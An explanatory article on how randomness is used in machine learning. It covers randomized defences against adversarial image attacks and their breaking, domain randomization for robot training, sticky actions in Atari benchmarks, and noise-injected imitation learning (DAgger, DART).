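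Xie and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and designed each alteration to work on 21 of the possible versions. In the worst case, Inception-v3's accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 versions as "computationally impossible".

Dhillon and colleagues randomized the network instead. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, resembles dropout at prediction time but is more likely to keep units with large activations. In each layer, the program draws units at random a set number of times, with each unit's chance proportional to the size of its activation. It switches off the units it never drew and divides the activations of the rest by their probability of surviving. If four units have activations of 2, 0.5, 1 and 3, and the program makes four draws, the unit with activation 3 survives 92% of the time and the unit with activation 0.5 survives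 27% of the time. Because the units with the largest activations usually survive, an engineer can add pruning to a trained network without retraining it.

Ordinary dropout at prediction time gave little protection in their tests. They suspect that training with dropout makes all the thinned networks behave alike, which would leave the attacker with little variation to overcome.

### The obfuscated-gradients study

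Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, as in training, but they change the pixels to raise the loss rather than the weights to lower it. A defence can make this gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call such a gradient obfuscated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The gradient may be missing or wrong, vary at random, or, after a very long computation, become too large or too small to use.

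"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine lacked proofs but were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network and the defence but not the random draws. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | How it works | Images | Accuracy under attack |
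| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Activation pruning | Switches off random units | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image, partly at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distance from neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
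| PixelDefend | Uses a generative model to make the image more typical | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

In most rows, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The limit was about half as large for cascade adversarial training, and the researchers measured changes differently for the input transformations and Defense-GAN, so the rows don't rank the defences.

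The top three defences rely at least partly on randomness. In their designers' tests, the strongest input transformations had kept accuracy above 60%, and resizing and padding had kept it at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of resizing and padding to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. This test is demanding because a classifier with only a 10% chance of being right on each run would still be right at least once in ten runs 65% of the time. In terms of the game, then, an alteration that fools nearly all the variations existed for these images.

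The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and neither needs randomness at prediction time. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its designers had claimed.

### Why averaging defeats the randomness

A random defence gives a different loss each time it runs, but its average loss over all possible draws is a fixed function of the image, which an attacker can target instead. Dropout shows that random gradients don't prevent this. In training with dropout, each step's gradient comes from a different thinned network, yet the loss still falls because the random errors largely cancel. The same cancellation helps an attacker, who uses gradients to change pixels instead of weights.

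Athalye and colleagues say that the earlier attack on the resizing and padding defence overfitted to the 21 versions of the image it used. Varying the versions during the attack prevents this, just as training a bird classifier on photos with random backgrounds keeps it from relying on the background. The defence's randomness can therefore help the attacker find alterations that work under all conditions.

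Dhillon and colleagues worked out that the attacker's best response to pruning is to follow the average gradient, but they tested pruning mainly against a weak attack that changes the image in a single step.

Defenders often average as well, because users want accurate and consistent answers. The competition entry averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image, which made it close to a fixed classifier. Randomized smoothing averages too, but its proof applies to the result of the vote, so it covers attackers who average.

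#### A correction to the study

Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found a mistake in the 2018 study. Carlini had implemented the pruning defence for that study without averaging over several runs. To reach the reported accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images, he had to make twice as many draws as the designers prescribed. As a result, the program pruned fewer units and the defence was weaker.

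When the two researchers corrected this and averaged over 100 runs, the original attack no longer worked. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer on fewer than half of the images. But alterations made for the ordinary network, with no pruning, succeeded on 70%. An attack designed without considering the defence shouldn't do better than one designed to account for it, so this was a sign that the gradient was still misleading.

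Dhillon and Carlini then attacked the pruned network using the ordinary network as a guide, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 study was therefore right that pruning fails, but averaging was not enough to show it. The attack worked because every pruned network is a disturbed copy of the same fixed network, so inputs that fool the original tend to fool the copies. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had published their code.

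### Switching between separately trained parts

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence meant to avoid building every random variant around one original network. The researchers noticed that networks with the same design but different random starting weights have different weak spots. Their method divides a network into blocks and gives each block several alternative versions, called channels. A block's channels have the same structure but separately trained weights. For every input, the program picks one channel per block at random. Two blocks with 30 channels each give 900 possible networks, none of which is the original.

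They train the blocks in order. First they train each channel of the first block from its own random start, then freeze the block. They train the second block while the first switches between its channels at random, so the second block's channels learn to work with any of the channels before them. This takes extra memory because the program has to store the weights of every channel.

On CIFAR-10, the 900-path network was 78.7% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 79.2% for the original. Two strong attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, succeeded on 51.1% and 54.5% of images. Both succeeded on 100% of images against the other random defences tested (pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise). Adversarial training stopped somewhat more attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 7 percentage points.

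Wang and colleagues, who published after the obfuscated-gradients study, tested an attacker who averages over several random draws. Using ten draws raised the attacker's success rate only slightly, and using more brought no significant gain. Fitting alterations to one fixed path worked worse than attacking the switching network directly, as one would expect if the paths have different weaknesses.

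The attacks may still not have been as strong as possible. They had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. Their listed step size of 0.1 is also about three times the largest change allowed to a pixel, if both numbers are on the same scale, so the search may have been too coarse. The protection depended heavily on the number of paths. With 25 paths (five channels in each of two blocks), one of the two attacks succeeded on 81.2% of images.

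### Noise inside the network

Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki, who also study the brain, devised an attack that noise on the input doesn't stop, according to the University of Tokyo's *Brain inspires more robust AI* (2023). The altered image can differ greatly from the original in its pixels, but it produces similar activations deeper in the network. When they added noise to those hidden layers, the network became less susceptible to the attack.

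This is a narrow result because the same two researchers designed both the attack and the defence. According to the University of Tokyo's press release, the defence works only on this kind of attack so far, and Ukita thinks future attackers may find ways around it. Activation pruning had randomized a network's inner layers five years before this work, and Wang and colleagues had already tested a 2017 method that adds noise before every convolutional layer. The release nevertheless presents the work as the first use of random noise in a network's inner layers.

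#### Learning how much noise to add

In these methods the engineer chooses the amount of noise, whereas *Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* (Wu and Han, 2025) describes a method that learns it during training. The method adds Gaussian noise to the activations just before the final layer and to that layer's weights, then rescales the activations and weights to a fixed length so that only the angle between them affects the answer.

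Ordinary training would tend to shrink the noise to zero, because noise makes it harder for the classifier to answer correctly. To prevent this, the loss includes a term −ln σ for each noise level σ. This term falls as σ rises, which favours more noise, but each further increase lowers it by less. The noise grows until the harm that more noise would do to the classifier's answers outweighs the drop in this term.

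The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. PGD improves an alteration over many small steps, here 20, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise | 92.2 | 80.4 | 84.5 |

AutoAttack should be a harder test than PGD, and it was for adversarial training. With learned noise, however, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack, which suggests that the randomness disrupted the attack. The 84.5% is therefore weak evidence that the network would withstand an attacker who accounts for the noise.

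Wu and Han also tested an attacker who averages over 80 random draws, and accuracy was still 78.3%. This is much better evidence, but activation pruning also withstood averaging until researchers used the unpruned network to guide the attack. A similar attack guided by the noise-free network would be a useful check here, especially because noise in the activations alone raised accuracy under PGD from 2.3% to 75.2%, even though it enters only near the network's output.

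#### Copying the variability of neurons

Neurons in the brain's cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and the variations of different neurons are often correlated. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correlated noise makes artificial networks more robust. The researchers ran a network on clean and altered versions of the same images, and measured how the activations in one layer changed and which of them changed together. They then added random noise with the same pattern to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

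The pattern of the noise affected accuracy under attack, even when its average strength was the same. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 54% with correlated noise, 37% with uncorrelated noise that varied in strength between units, and 26% with uncorrelated noise of equal strength in every unit.

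Correlated noise also helped against ordinary damage when its pattern came from similar damage. Noise patterned on motion blur raised accuracy on heavily blurred pictures from 30% to 64%. Patterns from other kinds of damage mostly gave little or no benefit, but patterns from one kind of attack often helped against others.

Preble and colleagues used standard attacks and don't say whether the attacker averaged over the noise, so their accuracy figures may be too high. Even on these tests, adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD compared with 57% for correlated noise. They describe the method as a proof of concept. They also tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where correlated noise again did better than uncorrelated noise at the best noise strengths.

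### Whether a fixed classifier can do as well

In the two-classifier game, the coin flip beats both A and B, but another fixed classifier could beat the coin flip. It would answer as B does on pictures with alteration 1 and as A does on pictures with alteration 2, so it would be right on both. A majority vote can also beat a random pick. With three classifiers, if each alteration fools only one, a random pick is right 2/3 of the time and a vote is always right. But a vote is always wrong if each alteration fools two, while a random pick is still right 1/3 of the time.

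If there are only two classes and the attacker can freely make any alteration up to a set size, then for every random classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "waterbird" for the image x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever p(x) is greater than t.

For a picture of a waterbird, the attacker picks the alteration with the lowest value of p(x), which we call m. The random classifier is right with probability m. The fixed one is right if t is below m, which also has probability m if we draw t uniformly between 0 and 1. For a landbird, the attacker picks the alteration with the highest value of p(x), M, and both probabilities are 1 − M. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers are therefore exactly as accurate under attack as the random one,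 so some threshold must do at least as well.

The fixed classifier may be hard to build, because an engineer would have to find a good threshold and run the random classifier many times on each image to estimate p(x). A random choice may still beat every classifier the engineer actually has, as it does in the game.

Randomness can also beat every fixed classifier in some situations. According to Wu and Han's summary, *Randomization Matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) showed limits of deterministic classifiers and found that random mixtures can be more robust under specific conditions. Randomness can help, for example, when the attacker is penalized for altering images. Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a waterbird and a picture of a landbird into the same ambiguous image. The attacker gains 1 point for fooling the classifier and loses 0.6 points for each picture altered. A fixed classifier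 has to give the ambiguous image one label, so the attacker gains 0.4 points by altering the picture of the other bird. If the classifier flips a coin for that image instead, an attack succeeds half the time, and the attacker loses 0.1 points on average. The attacker then does better to leave both pictures alone, and the classifier gets both right. If there is no penalty, the attacker alters both pictures, and the coin flip is right half the time, the same as the fixed classifier.

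## Randomized simulators and games

The random defences for image classifiers change the classifier each time it runs. Engineers who train robots usually randomize the training environment instead, so the finished robot can act without randomness. They train a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its next action, in a simulation whose physics and appearance change between attempts. This is called domain randomization. Similarly, researchers who train programs to play video games sometimes make the controls slightly unreliable, so that a program can't win by memorizing moves.

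### Why a policy fails outside its simulator

Robots often learn by trial and error, which can take millions of attempts. That would be slow and sometimes dangerous on real hardware, so most of the learning happens in a simulator. But no simulator matches reality exactly, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists bending parts, play between gear teeth, wear and fluid motion among the effects that simulators of the time left out.

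Even a policy with one parameter can fail badly on a robot that differs from its simulator. Suppose a robot tilts by x degrees and its policy sends the motors a correction of kx. The tilt after one step is (1 − bk)x, where b is the strength of the motors relative to the simulated ones. In a simulator where b is always 1, the best policy is k = 1, which removes the whole tilt in one step. On a real robot with b = 2.2, the same policy turns a tilt of 10° into −12°, then 14.4°, then −17.3°, and the robot soon falls over.

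Now suppose the simulator draws b at random between 0 and 2 at the start of each attempt. The average squared tilt after one step is x² times

1 − 2k × (mean of b) + k² × (mean of b²).

The mean of b is 1 and the mean of b² is 4/3, so the best k is 3/4. On the robot with b = 2.2, the tilt now goes from 10° to −6.5° to 4.2°, and the robot steadies itself, even though 2.2 lies outside the range used in training.

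The new policy is worse on a robot that matches the original simulator, leaving a quarter of the tilt after each step where the old policy left none. When b has a mean of 1, the best k is 1/(1 + the variance of b), so a wider range always produces a policy that makes smaller corrections.

### Reality as one more variation

Tobin and colleagues randomized appearance rather than physics. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera picture, using only pictures from a crude renderer. Every surface got a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. The lights, the camera's position and angle, and the other objects on the table, of which there were up to ten, also varied. They hoped that, with enough variety, the network would treat a real photograph as just another variation.

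Random textures work for the same reason as random backgrounds in the bird classifier. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states formally that training discourages the network from using anything in the picture that is independent of the correct answer.

On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. The gap had shrunk, and the network was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

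Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. When the training pictures had no other objects in them, the error on real photographs with other objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random pixel noise raised it only to 1.9 cm. Pixel noise presumably mattered little because rendered and real pictures differ much more in texture, lighting and clutter than in graininess.

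### OpenAI's robot hand

Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied the method to both vision and physics. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they trained a five-fingered hand to solve the puzzle. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hard part was turning them without dropping the cube.

One network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. When the team trained it without randomization, its average orientation error was 4.0° on simulated pictures and 128.8° on real ones. Random guessing would give about 126.5°, so nothing the network had learned about orientation carried over to real pictures. With randomization, the error was 6.5° on simulated pictures and 7.8° on real ones.

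A second network, the policy, moved the fingers. It trained in a simulator that varied friction, the cube's size and mass, the delay between command and movement, and sensor errors. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

#### How the ranges widen

In the team's earlier work, people had chosen these ranges by hand, which took a lot of tuning. Automatic domain randomization replaces the tuning with a simple loop:

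1. Training starts in a single environment, with values measured on the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. From time to time, the program picks one parameter and one end of its range at random. It sets the parameter to that value, draws the others from their current ranges, and records how well the policy does.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves it inwards.

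For example, if the policy still does well when friction is at its current maximum, the maximum rises. The remaining training attempts draw every parameter from within its range, so the difficulty increases as the policy improves.

#### Comparison with fixed ranges

Akkaya and colleagues made their main comparison on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets. The table gives the average number of targets reached over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

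| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies were trained with the same settings and did about equally well in simulation, but one reached five times as many targets on the real hand. A good score in simulation was therefore poor evidence that a policy would work in reality.

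The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-set ranges, which came from an earlier project and weren't retuned after the team changed both the hand and the simulator. In that earlier project, a policy trained with them reached 18.8 targets on average. So the result shows that automatic ranges save a lot of retuning, but it doesn't show that they beat carefully tuned ones after the same amount of training.

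To test whether wide ranges would have been enough without gradual widening, the team trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at four sizes that the automatic method had reached at different stages. In simulation, the policy with gradually widening ranges learned much faster than all four. Among those four, wider ranges led to slower learning, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds when the simulation varies a lot and so has little to learn from.

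#### Results with the cube

The researchers tested each policy on the cube in ten trials, all using the same random scramble of 43 steps (26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube). To save labour, they had the hand start with a solved cube and scramble it, which is about as hard as solving it.

| Training | Face angles from | Average steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
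| Ranges set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. However, the full scramble was close to a worst case, because almost every position of the cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. The training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

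The team then tested the hand in conditions that the simulator had never included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips in each case. But the team did not count successes and failures, so the tests don't show how much the glove or the tied fingers reduced the hand's performance.

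#### Learning which world it is in

The policy's memory, which carried information from one moment to the next, seems to explain much of its flexibility. In simulation, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the next flip was slower again. When they disabled a random joint, the policy failed much more often at first and then gradually recovered, though never completely. After a few seconds of handling, a small separate network could predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. Accuracy was only 50 to 60% for the cube's mass.

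In the toy robot example, a policy with memory can make one cautious correction, compare the tilt before and after, and calculate b. It can then choose k = 1/b and remove the rest of the tilt in one step. A policy with memory can therefore be much less cautious than a wide range would otherwise require, as long as b stays the same during the attempt.

### Walking robots and the costs of randomization

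Domain randomization is now routine in training humanoid robots. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) randomizes friction to prepare the robot for different floors, mass to prepare it for errors in the model of its body, and motor strength and delay to prepare it for motors that respond weakly or late. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy in 4,096 parallel simulations, drawing a new friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5 for each attempt, and then runs it on the real robot with no further training.

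Random changes can happen at different times. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid to sprint and take sharp corners, randomizes some properties once at the start, such as the robot's mass, which it changes by up to 5 kg. It randomizes others at each reset, and every 5 to 10 seconds it shoves the simulated robot, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction.

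Choosing the ranges is largely a matter of judgement. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk on mixed terrain, deliberately keeps its variations moderate. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) adjusted ranges from earlier work and compared them with narrower and wider ones. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with the chosen ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Wider ranges generally help a robot in unfamiliar conditions, but they make the policy conservative and it does worse in ordinary conditions, as the toy robot did. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

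Randomization also can't prepare a robot for an effect that the simulator leaves out. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained humanoids to imitate human movement, and some behaviours that worked in simulation made the real robot stumble. It kept its ankles stiff, which no variation in the training had penalized, so it tripped whenever a foot landed at an unexpected angle. Adding random bumps to the simulated ground fixed this, but the researchers knew what was missing only after the real robot had stumbled. They also started training on flat ground, because early randomization would have interfered with learning the style of the movements.

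Sometimes engineers have to improve the simulator itself. Akkaya and colleagues first modelled the Rubik's cube with perfectly cubic pieces, and the simulated faces jammed unless they were almost exactly aligned. Real pieces have rounded corners, so the team bevelled the simulated ones, since varying friction or mass could not correct their shape. They also used small networks with random weights to disturb the simulation, hoping that a policy used to strange disturbances would cope with effects they couldn't identify.

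#### What theory can prove

Recent theory covers a much simpler kind of system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, and the penalty to be minimized is a sum of squares. The toy robot is the smallest example. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares three ways to design a controller after estimating a system from experiments. An engineer can treat the estimate as exact, prepare for the worst system consistent with the data (robust control), or minimize the average penalty over a range of plausible systems (domain randomization).

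With a well-chosen range, domain randomization improves at the best possible rate as the number of experiments grows. The paper's guarantee for robust control is weaker, and the researchers conjecture that this is because robust control is inherently cautious. However, treating the estimate as exact also achieves the best rate. The theorem shows that randomization doesn't worsen the long-run rate of improvement, but it doesn't prove an advantage when data are scarce, which is when an engineer would most want one.

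Other work examines whether training finds the best controller for a given range. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) studies when following the gradient of the average cost succeeds, and notes that many practical projects rely on rules of thumb such as gradually increasing the difficulty. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a procedure that lowers the average cost at every step without making the controller unstable. It leaves nonlinear systems to future work, and a walking robot is highly nonlinear because its feet keep hitting the ground. Even with this theory, choosing what to vary still involves guesswork, and *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) calls the choice highly dependent on the task.

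The 2025 paper on policy gradients also distinguishes domain randomization from noise that changes at every step. Suppose the toy robot's motor strength is 2.2 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise, and the policy uses k = 1. If the simulator redraws the strength at every step, the average squared tilt shrinks by 86% per step and the policy looks excellent. But a real robot whose motors always have a strength of 2.2 falls over. The simulator has to keep the same strength for a whole attempt to reveal this failure.

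### Memorized games and sticky actions

A simulator can also be too predictable. The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers test learning programs on dozens of Atari 2600 games. The original console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same moves from the same start led to the same result. A program could get a high score by finding one good sequence of moves and replaying it.

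*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random move. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Under a proposed remedy called sticky actions, the game has a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In a sequence of 100 moves, each different from the one before, every move has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

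Stuck actions do little harm to a player who reacts to the screen. A new action takes effect a third of a time step late on average, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 steps a second. The player can also choose a different action while the old one is stuck. In Q\*bert, where a player loses a life by hopping off the pyramid, the player can release the joystick before landing, and the character will probably stop in time.

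The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. Both programs trained under the conditions in which they were scored.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
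| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost to DQN on every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. Scores for Sarsa, a simpler learning method, fell by up to 19%, so the noise can hurt even programs that react to the game.

Many researchers had used a weaker precaution, in which the program does nothing for a random number of time steps before it starts to play. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so programs like the Brute still do well. A dispute soon arose over this difference.

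### The dispute over Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with rewards so rare that a program making random moves hardly ever finds one. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) announced an average score of over 400,000, compared with a previous best of 11,347.

Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of situations it has reached and the moves that led to each. It repeatedly picks a situation, returns to it by loading a saved state of the game, and makes random moves from there. This finds high-scoring sequences of moves, but one late move can ruin them. In the second phase, a neural network learns to play from these sequences as if they were human demonstrations. It first practises near the end of a sequence, then from earlier and earlier starting points.

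Lehman and colleagues had added only the random wait at the start of the game. In a blog post written the same day, Irpan (2018) objected that the earlier results they compared theirs with had used sticky actions. He thought they could easily fix this by repeating the second phase with sticky actions. The score of over 400,000 also depended on the researchers supplying information about the game, such as the character's position and number of keys. Without this information, the average score was 35,410.

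The team retrained with sticky actions, and the scores stayed high. *Go-Explore* (2019) reported an average of 43,763 without the extra information and 666,474 with it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reported 1,731,645 with the extra information, above the human record of 1.2 million. The best earlier score with sticky actions was 11,618, reported in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

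Irpan's more serious objection was to searching for a solution without noise. He imagined an archery game with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50. In still air, the best policy is to aim for the tiny one. If wind cuts the chance of hitting it to 10%, while the larger one is still hit 80% of the time, aiming for the tiny one averages 10 points and aiming for the larger one averages 40, so a program that learned to aim in still air would choose the wrong target.

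The later results suggest that this happens less often than one might fear. On 11 hard games, Ecoffet and colleagues compared scores from the noiseless search with scores after noisy retraining. Seven rose, one stayed the same and three fell. The largest relative fall was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588, where noise may have made a good noiseless solution unreliable. Retraining can also improve on the original sequences because the network learns from ten of them and can adjust its play to earn more points.

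Irpan also complained that the method needs a game it can reset to any saved state, which the real world doesn't allow. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a version that trains a policy to return to earlier states by playing, so it can cope with noise throughout training. But according to *TopoExplore* (2026), the standard form of the method still restores a saved state or replays stored moves.

Noise can also hinder programs that explore by seeking out situations they predict badly, because a randomly repeated move stays unpredictable however often it happens. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), one such program almost immediately stopped finding new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when sticky actions were on and curiosity was its only reward. A modified version, designed not to reward surprises due purely to chance, found most of the rooms.

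## Training on deliberate mistakes so that a model learns to recover

Robots and game-playing programs that learn by trial and error make many mistakes in training and have to deal with the consequences. In imitation learning, a robot instead learns from recordings of an expert, and it may never see a mistake because a good expert rarely gets into trouble. Language models have a similar problem, because people usually delete their errors before they publish a text. Researchers in both fields have therefore deliberately added mistakes to the training examples, together with the steps that correct them.

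### How small errors compound

An early self-driving car learned to steer from recordings of a human driver. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that the car would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. The driver had presumably kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of getting back to it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

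T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is also the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so the bound does not rule out complete failure. A learner that recovers immediately after each mistake would have an average loss of only 100 × 0.01 = 1.

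The bound describes the worst case, but losses are also large in simple examples. If one mistake leaves the learner lost for the rest of the task, it is lost for an average of 37 steps out of 100. Over 200 steps, the average is 114, about three times as many. Sometimes a learner gets back on track by luck. Suppose it has to alternate between 0 and 1, looking only at the last digit it wrote. One slip makes every digit wrong until another slip corrects the sequence. A formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives about 29 wrong digits out of 100 for this learner.

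Ross and colleagues also give a smaller bound, uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one mistake would add to the total loss if the expert took over right after it. If u is 3, the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate is 3 instead of 100.

Recovery therefore depends on both the task and the training. If a single mistake can send a car off a cliff, u is large and the smaller bound helps little. Even when mistakes are easy to correct, the learner still needs a low error rate in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which flawless recordings don't cover.

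### DAgger and DART

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects examples from exactly those situations:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation.
3. The program adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it and returns to step 2.

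They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length, T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy could do on all the data collected. Its expected number of mistakes then grows with T instead of T².

DAgger can be hard for the expert, who has to judge the right action without being in control, like a driving instructor who may not touch the wheel. The early policies are bad, so a real robot running them may damage itself or its surroundings. DAgger also has to retrain the policy after every round.

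DART avoids this by disturbing the expert instead. While the expert controls the robot, a program adds random noise to the commands before they reach the motors. The robot drifts off course and the expert steers it back. The program records the expert's commands without the noise, so the robot learns to correct errors without being given them as examples to copy.

The noise should resemble the trained robot's errors, but these aren't known until after training. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They record demonstrations, train a provisional policy, measure how its commands differ from the expert's, and use the differences to set the noise for the next round. If the policy's steering is off by 1°, −1°, 2° and −2° in four situations, the average squared error is 2.5, so the noise gets a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6°. When there are several commands, the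 noise also copies the pattern of errors across them, so a policy that steers badly but controls its speed well leads to noise mostly in the steering. The engineer can then scale the noise up, since a policy trained on little data is likely to do worse in control than on the expert's recordings. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) builds on this procedure and adds more flexible policies.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that noise lowers an upper limit on how much worse the robot does in the situations it encounters when acting on its own than in the recorded ones. The limit depends on a measure of how much the two sets of situations differ. Without noise, that measure is infinite if the robot makes any error, because an undisturbed expert would never have taken the same action. Any amount of Gaussian noise makes it finite. The proof therefore shows that noise can help, but not how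 much. Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the robot can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

#### Tests of DART

Laskey and colleagues trained four simulated bodies to move forward, including a humanoid with 17 controls. The expert was a program that had already learned the task. DART matched DAgger on all four bodies, while plain copying did worse on the humanoid and on a two-legged walker. On the humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. Its noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during recording, whereas the policies that DAgger put in control earned 80% less than the expert. Noise of a fixed size, equal in every direction, worked badly, so measuring the policy's errors helped.

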